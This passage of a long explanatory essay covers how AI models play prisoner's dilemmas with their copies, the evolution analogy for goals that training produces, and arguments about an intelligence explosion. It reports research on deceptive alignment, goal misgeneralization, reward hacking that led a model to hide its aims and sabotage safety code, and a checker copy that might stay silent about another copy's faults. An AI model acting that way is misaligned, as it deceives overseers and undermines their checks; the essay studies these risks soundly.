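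The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. Nearly all of it was about getting the best result for the model itself, with little concern for the other player. The argument that similar players would reach the same decision became more common as scores rose. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory does. However, another language model classified the reasoning, and what a model writes may not be what determines its choice.

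A similarity score is also open to interpretation, and the interpretation can change which choice is better. If 50% means that the players make the same choice half the time, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth $1.50 and defecting $2.50. In Kundu and colleagues' mathematical model, 50% is instead the chance that the other player would switch if you did, rather than keep to the original plan. If both plan to cooperate, switching to defection is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = $2.50, less than the $3 from cooperating.

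Experiments on people would have been a poor guide to some of these results. Shafir and Tversky's participants often cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move. The newer models, though trained on human text, almost never did so unless something suggested that the other player was similar. The human experiments were a better guide to how much presentation matters. Some models cooperated much less when Kundu and colleagues described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise.

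Developers can't assume that cooperation between similar models is always good. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work may want the checker to report a fault even when both copies would do better if both kept quiet. A model that cooperates with its copies in a prisoner's dilemma might also keep quiet here, so the company would need to test the checker in that role.

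## Human desires as evidence about the goals that training produces

A decision theory takes an agent's goals as given, but AI developers can't. They choose only a reward and a set of training examples, and training determines what the finished system pursues, if anything. The result could surprise them, according to an old argument that compares training with human evolution.

Natural selection favored genes whose carriers left more surviving descendants. Yet people mostly want other things, such as good food, status and affection, and many use contraception so that sex won't lead to children. If AI training works similarly, developers who select for helpful answers might get a system with a goal other than being helpful.

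The selection criterion is the measure that determines which designs a process keeps, such as number of descendants or amount of reward. The learned goal is whatever the resulting system uses to choose among its actions. According to the analogy, the two can differ even after a very long period of selection.

### From taste buds to neural networks

Yudkowsky made the biological half of the argument in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them led people to the calories they needed. Ice cream now appeals to the same taste buds, although many people would be healthier without it. Yudkowsky writes that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He concludes that organisms carry out adaptations that worked for their ancestors, without aiming at the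 result that made those adaptations common. Taste buds evolved because they contributed to reproductive success, but they contain no record of that criterion. Similarly, a Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, although its designer meant it to turn screws.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why evolution produced such indirect desires. To hide nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would need to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any had a brain capable of this. An urge to hide nuts was much easier for evolution to find, and it worked well enough, even though a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of what they hide.

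*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned the analogy into a technical framework. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search through options. Training is an optimizer, and the network it produces might be one too. The paper calls the criterion that training optimizes for the base objective and the network's own goal the mesa-objective. In the analogy, evolution corresponds to training and the human brain to the network.

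They illustrate the danger with an imaginary maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" then earns the same reward, so training on a million more mazes of this kind couldn't favor one goal over the other. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the agent might skillfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

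The maze example doesn't depend on any facts about people. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. An existence proof shows that something can happen but not how often it does.

Some critics also dispute the biology behind the analogy. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and was never itself the target. On this view, evolution selected for traits such as a liking for sugar, and people do like sugar. The analogy would then suggest that AI systems will usually do what training selected them to do. This makes the human case less surprising, but training could still select for behavior that developers don't want, such as agreeing with users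 because raters rewarded agreement.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success by the measure of evolution, because intelligence led to far more humans instead of to extinction. That is true so far, but human numbers grew while people were mostly pursuing food, sex and company, and birth rates have since dropped below replacement level in many rich countries. So a desire can serve a selection criterion for thousands of years and then stop when circumstances change.

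### Learning within one life

In 2022, the AI researchers Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different comparison, in which the brain corresponds to the network in training and the brain's built-in rewards correspond to the reward function. They argued that evolution produced a learning process, and that each person's values develop from that process during a single lifetime rather than being chosen directly by evolution.

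The comparison with humans seems more hopeful because people often come to care about specific things outside themselves, including animals that have no power over them. Researchers can study the learning process that causes this. However, people may treat each other well partly because nobody is much more powerful than everyone else, and an advanced AI may be much more powerful than people.

This analogy also doesn't imply that a learner's goal will match its reward. Someone may come to love a particular dog or want a diamond ring, although the brain's built-in rewards contain no concept of either. Learned goals can therefore differ from the criterion under both comparisons, but the comparisons have different implications for how well someone who understood the learning process could predict the difference.

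### What the genome can specify

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) gives a supporting argument that uses cognitive biases. Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree as it learns, but nobody knows beforehand which part of the network will hold that concept, or in what form. So before training, the engineers can't write a program that detects when the system is thinking about trees and rewards it. Turner thinks the genome has the same limitation because it exists before the person has learned anything, so it can't specify wiring that recognizes the thought of death and responds with fear.

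Turner applies this argument to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. To build in this bias directly, the genome would have to specify a circuit that detects when a person perceives a sunk cost. To build in the framing effect, in which a change of wording changes people's choices, it would have to specify a circuit that detects when a decision involves probabilities. He infers that such biases probably result from learning, together with simple built-in rewards and the general design of the brain.

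The genome can access the senses because the nerve cells of the eye develop in predictable places, so it could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. Turner argues that it can't rely on learned concepts being in predictable places too, because people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit wired to a fixed place for the concept of a person would miss that concept in blind people, yet they also care about others. By August 2022, he put the chance that the genome directly accesses several interesting mental events at about 3%.

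The evidence on inherited and early-developing traits is more mixed than one would conclude from that number. A commenter on Turner's essay reports that psychologists used to think people had a built-in fear of snakes, but that newer work points to built-in attention to snake-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn. This fits Turner's account well.

The same commenter cites the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a 1966 study of 16 societies, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected. The researchers suggested that people learn the illusion from living among square corners. But in 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues found that children in India who had been born blind saw the illusion almost immediately after surgery gave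 them sight, which years of looking at corners can't easily explain.

Sunk costs present a similar difficulty. In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that the longer mice, rats and people had waited for a reward, the less likely they were to give up. The bias therefore doesn't seem to require an abstract concept of a sunk cost that only humans learn. It could still come from a simple reward mechanism that mammals share, as Turner would expect, but inheritance would then explain more of the bias than the word "learned" implies.

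Another commenter uses imprinting to show how the genome might influence a learned concept without encoding where in the brain that concept forms. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and then learns to recognize her in detail. The genome supplies only a crude detector that works at the right time. The genome can also use bodily signals such as hunger, which existed long before large brains. These routes allow evolution more control over what people value than Turner's examples suggest, though they don't refute his claim about direct wiring.

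The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized Turner and Pope's theory using behavior genetics in *The heritability of human values* (2022). A trait is heritable to the extent that genetic differences account for differences among people in a population. If values are heritable, then genes influence them, but the genome doesn't necessarily contain them. For example, a gene that made sugar taste stronger could make a love of dessert heritable without containing any information about dessert.

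Turner's argument mainly uses a fact about AI to explain people. The inference back to AI is that if people come to care about each other even though the genome can't locate their concepts, developers may not need to locate a network's concepts either. This would be very important if correct, but it depends on how people acquire their values, which the biases don't reveal.

### The analogies compared

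The two analogies differ on several points that matter for training.

| | Human evolution | Learning in one life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | The network's parameters |
| What carries over | Genes, plus whatever culture preserves | Much of what the person has learned | The parameters, from each step to the next |
| How often feedback comes | About once a generation | Throughout life | At every training step, though one score may cover a long task |
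| Whether the learner understands the criterion | No, until very recently | Partly | Often well enough to describe it |

A commenter on *The heritability of human values* compares people's roughly 25,000 genes with the brain's 100 trillion or so connections to illustrate the difference in information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, far too little to specify them separately. The genome could still specify a few important desires, so the count is not enough without Turner's argument about location.

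Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and have a commercial interest in the question, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution could adjust motives only coarsely, through genes, while training adjusts every parameter that determines a model's behavior. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. The child, they argue, will very probably come to agree, so "you do get what you train for". But medieval merchants grew up with that rule and devised contracts that hid the interest, so a culture can teach people a rule and still leave them with a strong motive to get around it.

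Developers can also control every parameter without knowing what to change. In the maze with red doors, training can make fine adjustments to the whole network, but the rewards don't favor either goal over the other.

Some AI training now gives less frequent feedback, which makes it a little more like evolution. A language model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word. An agent that works on a programming task for an hour may get only a single score at the end, which leaves many possible explanations of what it did right. But developers can run the task again, inspect the attempt and change the score, none of which was possible in evolution.

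*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent with breeding. Unlike natural selection, breeding involves a person who has a purpose and can examine the results. Breeders have often got the traits they wanted, but they have also got unintended ones, such as the breathing problems common in pugs.

The last row of the table may matter most. Squirrels couldn't have aimed at having descendants, because they had no concept of descendants, but a language model has usually read about helpfulness and its developers' intentions before they start training it with rewards. This makes the intended goal easier to learn, but it also makes possible a failure that evolution's early products couldn't have shown. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system understands the training criterion and satisfies it during training only because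 doing so serves some other goal.

### Pope's criticism and a reply

Pope developed his objections in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve in many areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. The essay is partly about the speed of that improvement, and Pope also argues that the gap between human desires and reproductive success is no evidence about the goals of AI systems.

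His first reason is that evolution works on two levels. It selects genes, which build a brain that does its own learning. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the gene pool once. When the animal dies, most of what it learned is lost. Pope writes that to reproduce evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose criterion doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more resources than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He argues that no sensible developer would do this, even if they cared only about capabilities.

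Pope's second reason is that people alive today never lived in the ancestral environment. They learned their habits in a world that already had ice cream and contraception. He therefore treats ancient and modern people as separate training runs on different data, whereas people often describe humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. It isn't surprising when two systems trained on different data behave differently.

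This is persuasive about most of what people learn, but less so about their built-in rewards. Newborn babies already prefer sweet tastes, so that preference came from the ancestral environment, and each brain then learns from it. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer who designs a reward for one setting and uses it to train models in another. That is a real risk, but it comes from the choice of reward, whereas the maze shows that even a correct reward can produce a wrong goal.

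Pope compares evolution to a fictional car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Once other companies know the cause, they can learn nothing from the explosions. Likewise, he thinks we should stop citing evolution as evidence altogether if we understand why it failed and AI developers don't do the same thing.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because it excludes any case whose mechanism we understand and don't find in AI. He adds that Pope and other skeptics don't apply it elsewhere.

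Pope's standard works better when applied to each mechanism separately. Death erases most of what an animal learned, and AI training has no equivalent, so that part of the analogy fails. But people's taste for sugar also outlasted its usefulness because sugar and good nutrition went together while selection was shaping the taste. Two things can go together by chance in any set of training data, so this mechanism does apply to AI. Researchers can create such correlations deliberately and measure the effects.

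### Evidence from trained systems

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character promises empirical evidence about AI but then returns to human evolution. The other had hoped for research on actual machine learning, some of which now exists.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

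The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. As with the red doors, "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behavior in the training levels. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of those levels, the failure became much less common. The experiment used a small network and a simple game, and a habit of running right would look the same as a goal of reaching the end, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show that the agent was an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

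Some experiments on language models have had results that the maze and squirrel examples wouldn't lead us to expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws for users who hadn't asked for them. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

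Anthropic found something similar with a reward that a company might use. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examines reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests in coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick was to make the program exit early in a way that counted as passing.

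The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that the researchers had never rewarded. It reasoned about hiding its aims, cooperated with fictional criminals and sometimes tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Later training on ordinary conversations improved its behavior in conversations, but some misbehavior continued when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks was more effective. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

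The researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. It does show that the selection criterion isn't enough to predict what a model learns, because the same reward for the same cheating had very different effects depending on whether the instructions permitted it.

One plausible explanation is that human writing associates cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more likely to behave badly in other ways. This would support Barnett and colleagues, who argue that the known misbehavior of AI systems looks human rather than alien. It also supports the comparison with childhood, since children learn different things from a game that allows bluffing and from getting away with a lie. Evolution has no equivalent of permission, or of a large body of text that the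 learner reads before selection starts.

However, bad behavior in one setting doesn't prove that a model has learned a wrong goal. Experiments by Hägele and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be pursuing an acceptable goal unreliably.

### What the human cases still add

Experiments are now better evidence than the evolution analogy that training can produce goals different from what it selects for, because researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the learned behavior changes. If people wanted only descendants, the analogy would have no example, but the CoinRun agent would still have run past the coin, and developers would still need to vary their training levels.

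The hardest question is about future systems that could do things today's systems can't. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendly behavior weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the coworker might be planning to poison everyone.

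The comparison leaves out a reason people trust coworkers. A coworker has a human brain and grew up among people, so experience with other people is good evidence about her. A language model has learned from human writing, but it has a different structure and a different history of rewards, and nobody knows how much of that experience applies to it. It could help to examine the model's internal activity, or to compare its behavior when there are signs that someone will check its work with its behavior when there are none.

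## Human error as evidence of how far and how fast AI could surpass people

A mistaken goal does more damage in a more capable system, so it matters how capable AI systems could become and how soon. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design even better ones. Bensinger reports that Yudkowsky came to prefer Good's term to "technological singularity", partly to separate his view from general forecasts of faster technological progress.

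Good's argument doesn't mention psychology. Later writers added research on human error, and the combined argument has four steps:

1. People make systematic errors of reasoning.
2. Many of these errors come from the way evolution built human brains, not from limits that would apply to any mind.
3. So much better reasoners than people are possible.
4. AI systems that improve themselves could become such reasoners quickly.

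The first three steps concern headroom, meaning how much better than people a reasoner could be. The fourth concerns speed.

In their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list better rationality among the advantages a machine could have over people. They write that people lack stable goals and often fail to carry out their own plans, while programmers could make a machine far more rational. The case for most of the other advantages, such as speed and easy copying, does not rely on research on bias.

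In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) draws some of his confidence in rapid AI self-improvement from research on heuristics and biases, which he thinks shows that humans are "very far short of optimal design". One of his examples is that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He admits that no single study establishes the conclusion, and calls it an impression one gets from long acquaintance with the field.

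### From errors to headroom

The second step is less certain than it seems. Language models reproduce several human biases even though they did not evolve, probably because they learned from human text. This shows that a machine can have these biases without a human brain, though not that the biases are unavoidable. Muehlhauser quotes a list of doubts about an intelligence explosion from a book by the economist Robin Hanson, who expects even very smart AI to display many biases.

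For any one error, the third step is easy. A few lines of code can obey the conjunction rule every time, and a pocket calculator can multiply three-digit numbers. But neither is a better reasoner than a person, because neither can do much else. To surpass people overall, a system would have to avoid their errors and keep what they do well, and people do some things very well for the hardware they have. Yudkowsky points out that Garry Kasparov could play competitive chess against Deep Blue while considering about two moves per second, when the computer considered many millions.

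The benefit of removing errors also depends on the task. Suppose a person gets each step of a problem right 95% of the time and a machine gets it right 99.5% of the time. On a single step, the difference hardly matters. On a task of 20 steps, where one mistake ruins the result, the person succeeds 36% of the time and the machine 90%. The person can complete such tasks at least half the time if they have no more than 13 steps, while the machine can do so for up to 138 steps.

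However, human errors show only part of how far AI could surpass people, because they measure how far people fall short of standards they can already state. The rest comes from things no human can do at all, since even someone who never made a mistake would still think at human speed with a human memory. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that thinking could run a million times faster without breaking any physical law, at which speed a year of thought would take 31 seconds.

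Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, argue on similar grounds that AI has room to surpass people. A digital system can read several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than a person can, and share what it has learned with its copies. Because these advantages grow with computing power, the researchers think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with roughly the intelligence of a typical person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

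They also describe a theoretical ceiling, an imaginary agent called AIXI. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, gives simpler worlds a higher starting probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can expect more reward on average across those worlds, given the same weights. AIXI's definition takes its standards from probability and decision theory and uses nothing about people. But no computer can run AIXI, so we can't use it to judge how close a real machine could get to the ceiling.

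Other limits apply even to a perfect reasoner. If a drug takes five years to show its effect, a perfect reasoner would also have to wait five years for the result, unless someone could simulate the patient accurately. Genewein and colleagues add that some problems take too much computation for any machine, that measurements have finite precision, and that building things takes time and energy. They conclude that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

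The claim that AI has room to surpass people therefore doesn't depend on the research on bias. Yudkowsky also says that, even without the psychology, there is no reason to think that building better minds suddenly becomes harder just above the human level. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different branch of psychology, the study of human experts. It suggests that AI could substantially improve on experts' pattern recognition and their ability to simulate events mentally, though it accepts that prediction has real limits.

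### Whether smarter means more rational

A more intelligent system may not be less biased. In *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability* (2008), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether university students with greater cognitive ability, as measured by SAT scores, were less biased. Across seven studies, the scores had little or no correlation with many biases, including anchoring, framing effects, the sunk cost fallacy, the conjunction error and the tendency to favor evidence for one's own side.

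In a further experiment, students with higher scores did better on some other problems. For example, they were less likely to call an argument valid just because they believed its conclusion. To explain the difference, Stanovich and West argue that a person avoids an error only if she knows the relevant rule, notices that it applies, and holds back her first answer while she works out a better one. Intelligence helps most with the last of these. In many of the studies, each student saw only one version of a problem, so nothing alerted the brighter students to the possible error.

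If a shortage of mental capacity caused these errors, students with more capacity should have made fewer of them. They didn't, so the errors seem to come from how people use their minds. This fits the claim that a different design could avoid the errors, but it also means that adding capacity may not remove them. A language model might state the conjunction rule perfectly and still fail to apply it to a question that calls for it. Cheung and colleagues found that newer models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did, so greater capability had evidently not removed that bias.

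Students at one university also cover a narrow range of ability, so a correlation that is weak among them could be stronger in a more varied group. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a much broader test of rational thinking, and people's total scores on it correlated substantially with their intelligence. It is safer to conclude that rational thinking is related to intelligence but some biases persist in very able people. Designers should therefore test for these biases instead of expecting them to disappear.

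An AI system could surpass people while keeping such biases, because an intelligence explosion requires skill at improving AI but doesn't require immunity to framing effects. People built today's systems despite having all the usual biases.

### Poor design or limited hardware

Resource rationality suggests instead that people err because they use shortcuts that may already be close to the best their brains can run. If so, a better program for the same brain would gain little, but a machine that can compute more with the same time and energy would have a different best program.

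In the earlier example of anchoring, a person whose time was worth $3 per step of thought did best to stop while she was still 5 points too high. No one could do better unless each step cost less. For a machine that pays 1 cent per step, the best policy is to take 11 steps, which leaves an error of about 0.02 points. A machine could therefore be much more accurate than the person even though she isn't badly designed.

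The distinction also matters for speed. If human errors come from poor algorithms, an AI system that found better ones could improve by rewriting its own code. But if they come from limited computation, it would need more computation, which takes money, electricity and chips. Yudkowsky's scenario depends mostly on better algorithms. He expects an AI system to make large gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly rent. A list of human biases doesn't show which kind of improvement is possible, because either cause could produce the same bias.

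### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence on speed comes from the fossil record. By his dates, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and modern humans appeared another 1.8 million years later. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

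Yudkowsky's second argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little further use, natural selection would favor a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. But our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, though he accepts that we can learn very little from this about how much more.

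Both arguments have gaps. Time is a poor measure of how much selection for intelligence took place, because selection may have concentrated on brains once our ancestors began to compete by thinking. The last 1.8 million years could contain far more of it than the 3.2 million before them. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but he argues that the gain from each mutation can't have fallen too far. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of descendants by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If the gain were 0.03%, the chance would be 0.06%, and evolution would have nearly stopped.

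Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets people accumulate knowledge across generations and which a species can gain only once. A lone chimpanzee with a slightly better brain would not have reached the Moon. If language explains much of the gap, a machine smarter than people might not surpass us by nearly as much as we surpassed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely over the threshold for accumulating knowledge this way, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another. That is possible, but there isn't enough evidence in fossils to tell.

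### Why headroom does not determine speed

Evolution also worked at a fairly steady pace from outside, whereas a self-improving system would supply its own effort. A simple growth model shows what this changes:

dI/dt = I^k

I is capability, starting at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The exponent k describes how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If k = 0.5, capability at time 2 is 4. If k = 1, growth is exponential and capability at time 2 is 7.4. If k = 2, capability goes to infinity at time 1. (Yudkowsky also uses the letter k, but for something else: how much new improvement each unit of improvement leads to, like the number of neutrons that each neutron releases in a nuclear reactor.)

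k can be thought of as having two parts, how fast a fixed research effort makes progress and how much that effort grows as the system improves. If a fixed team improves the system from outside and capability rises by the same amount each year, the rate doesn't depend on I. If the system does the research instead, with effort proportional to its capability, the rate becomes I, so k = 1. If the fixed team's progress was already exponential, the rate becomes I × I and k = 2. If the team's progress slowed as 1/√I, then k = 0.5. The value of k therefore depends mainly on how fast a constant research effort makes progress as the easier improvements run out.

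If the headroom extends to 1,000 times the starting capability, the model reaches that level just before time 1 with k = 2, at time 6.9 with k = 1 and at time 61 with k = 0.5. Human errors and headroom are the same in all three cases. If experiments had found that people were twice as biased, we might raise our estimate of the headroom, but we would have no reason to change k.

Early measurements of progress might not reveal k either.

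| k | Capability at time 2 | Capability at time 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 613 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 8,103 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 10 billion |

At time 2, the three curves are so close that measurement error could hide the differences. By time 9, one system is more than a million times as capable as another. With k = 1.1, capability goes to infinity at time 10, which no real system could do, so the model can describe growth only until something stops it.

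How fast an AI improves also depends on how soon it can reinvest its gains. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves its code in an hour could grow much faster than one that has to wait for new chips, even if each round of improvement yields the same gain.

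### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the fourth step. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but sees no good reason to expect the explosive growth that would carry it far beyond. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops, and in 1960 researchers extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026.

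His other objections explain why growth might slow. Good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

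Yudkowsky had discussed this problem a decade earlier. He agreed that adding scientists speeds up science surprisingly little, but he mostly blamed human institutions, which a single AI system spread over more hardware might not need. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would affect any researcher. Thorstad's argument is stronger where the easy discoveries have run out, but neither of them can say how much of the slowdown each cause explains.

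However, rising difficulty alone isn't enough to stop an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose the researchers were programs running on the chips, so that each doubling also doubled their speed. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next would take 24 × 1.14 / 2, or about 14 months, and the one after that about 8. The times would shrink because the researchers' speed would grow faster than the difficulty of the problem. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity.

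Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is more damaging to this calculation. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Building a chip factory takes time, however fast the designers think. If each generation of chips needed at least a year of construction, the doubling time could never fall below a year, and growth would be exponential at best. Thorstad also cites physical limits, such as overheating and the size of transistors, which are only about ten times as wide as an atom. An AI system could escape some of these constraints by improving its software, but it would have to keep finding improvements to make.

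Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. The scale also matters for the machine that made a tenth as many errors per step. Its accuracy rose only from 95% to 99.5%, but it could finish tasks ten times as long.

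Thorstad invited his opponents to supply measures that show exponential improvement. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This meets his request but doesn't establish an intelligence explosion, because steady exponential growth corresponds to k = 1, and spending on computation was also rising exponentially.

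Changing the scale also changes k. If capability grows linearly when measured by I, it grows exponentially when measured by e^I, even though the machine is the same. So a value of k means little unless we know what I measures. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much a system adds to further AI research. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one case, from the very start of computing, and that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have done what he did.

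Chess also shows that progress can come from better software as well as more computing power. Yudkowsky cites Deep Rybka 3, a later chess program rated about 500 points above Deep Blue on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Under the standard rating formula, that gap corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against Deep Blue. Human programmers made those improvements, so the comparison shows that better software was possible but doesn't show that a chess program could have found it.

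None of Thorstad's objections depends on how rational people are. They count against sustained explosive growth, but they don't rule out slower growth that still takes AI well past human ability.

### Evidence from AI research

Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth, which k above 1 produces, is a strong assumption, citing Thorstad. They expect frictions to eventually turn any such curve into an S-shape. But they think we can't yet know whether growth would level off just above human ability or far beyond it, because AI has only begun to automate AI research.

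Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation for AI is growing about tenfold each year. The estimate is the product of cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), rounded down from 11.25. At that rate, capability would grow linearly if it rises only with the logarithm of computation, and exponentially if it rises in proportion to computation. Self-improvement could make progress faster than either. They think it plausible that AI systems already contribute to AI progress, for example by producing better training data for their successors, and they mention a system that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips.

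In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

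Claude could do a large share of the work and still speed up research only modestly. Suppose the 26% had taken 26% of the researchers' time, and Claude now did it instantly. The rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would be only 35% faster. Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace this way. Beyond that point, the pace could increase quickly as the remaining human work shrank.

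However, researchers can't determine k from a single speed-up, whatever its size. They would need to measure, over several generations of models, how much faster each generation makes the research and how much more research the next improvement requires. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking these figures, but warn that the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

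## Bias in the researchers' own judgments about AI

Researchers have to rely on judgment as long as measurements can't settle how capable or dangerous AI will become. Research on bias might therefore help indirectly, if people who know about their own biases reason better about AI goals and risks.

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that anyone who assesses threats to humanity should know the research on cognitive biases. For example, people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall a similar one (the availability heuristic). Nobody can recall human extinction, so he expects people to underestimate its probability. He compares them to people on flood plains, who tend to prepare only for floods as bad as the worst they have seen recently.

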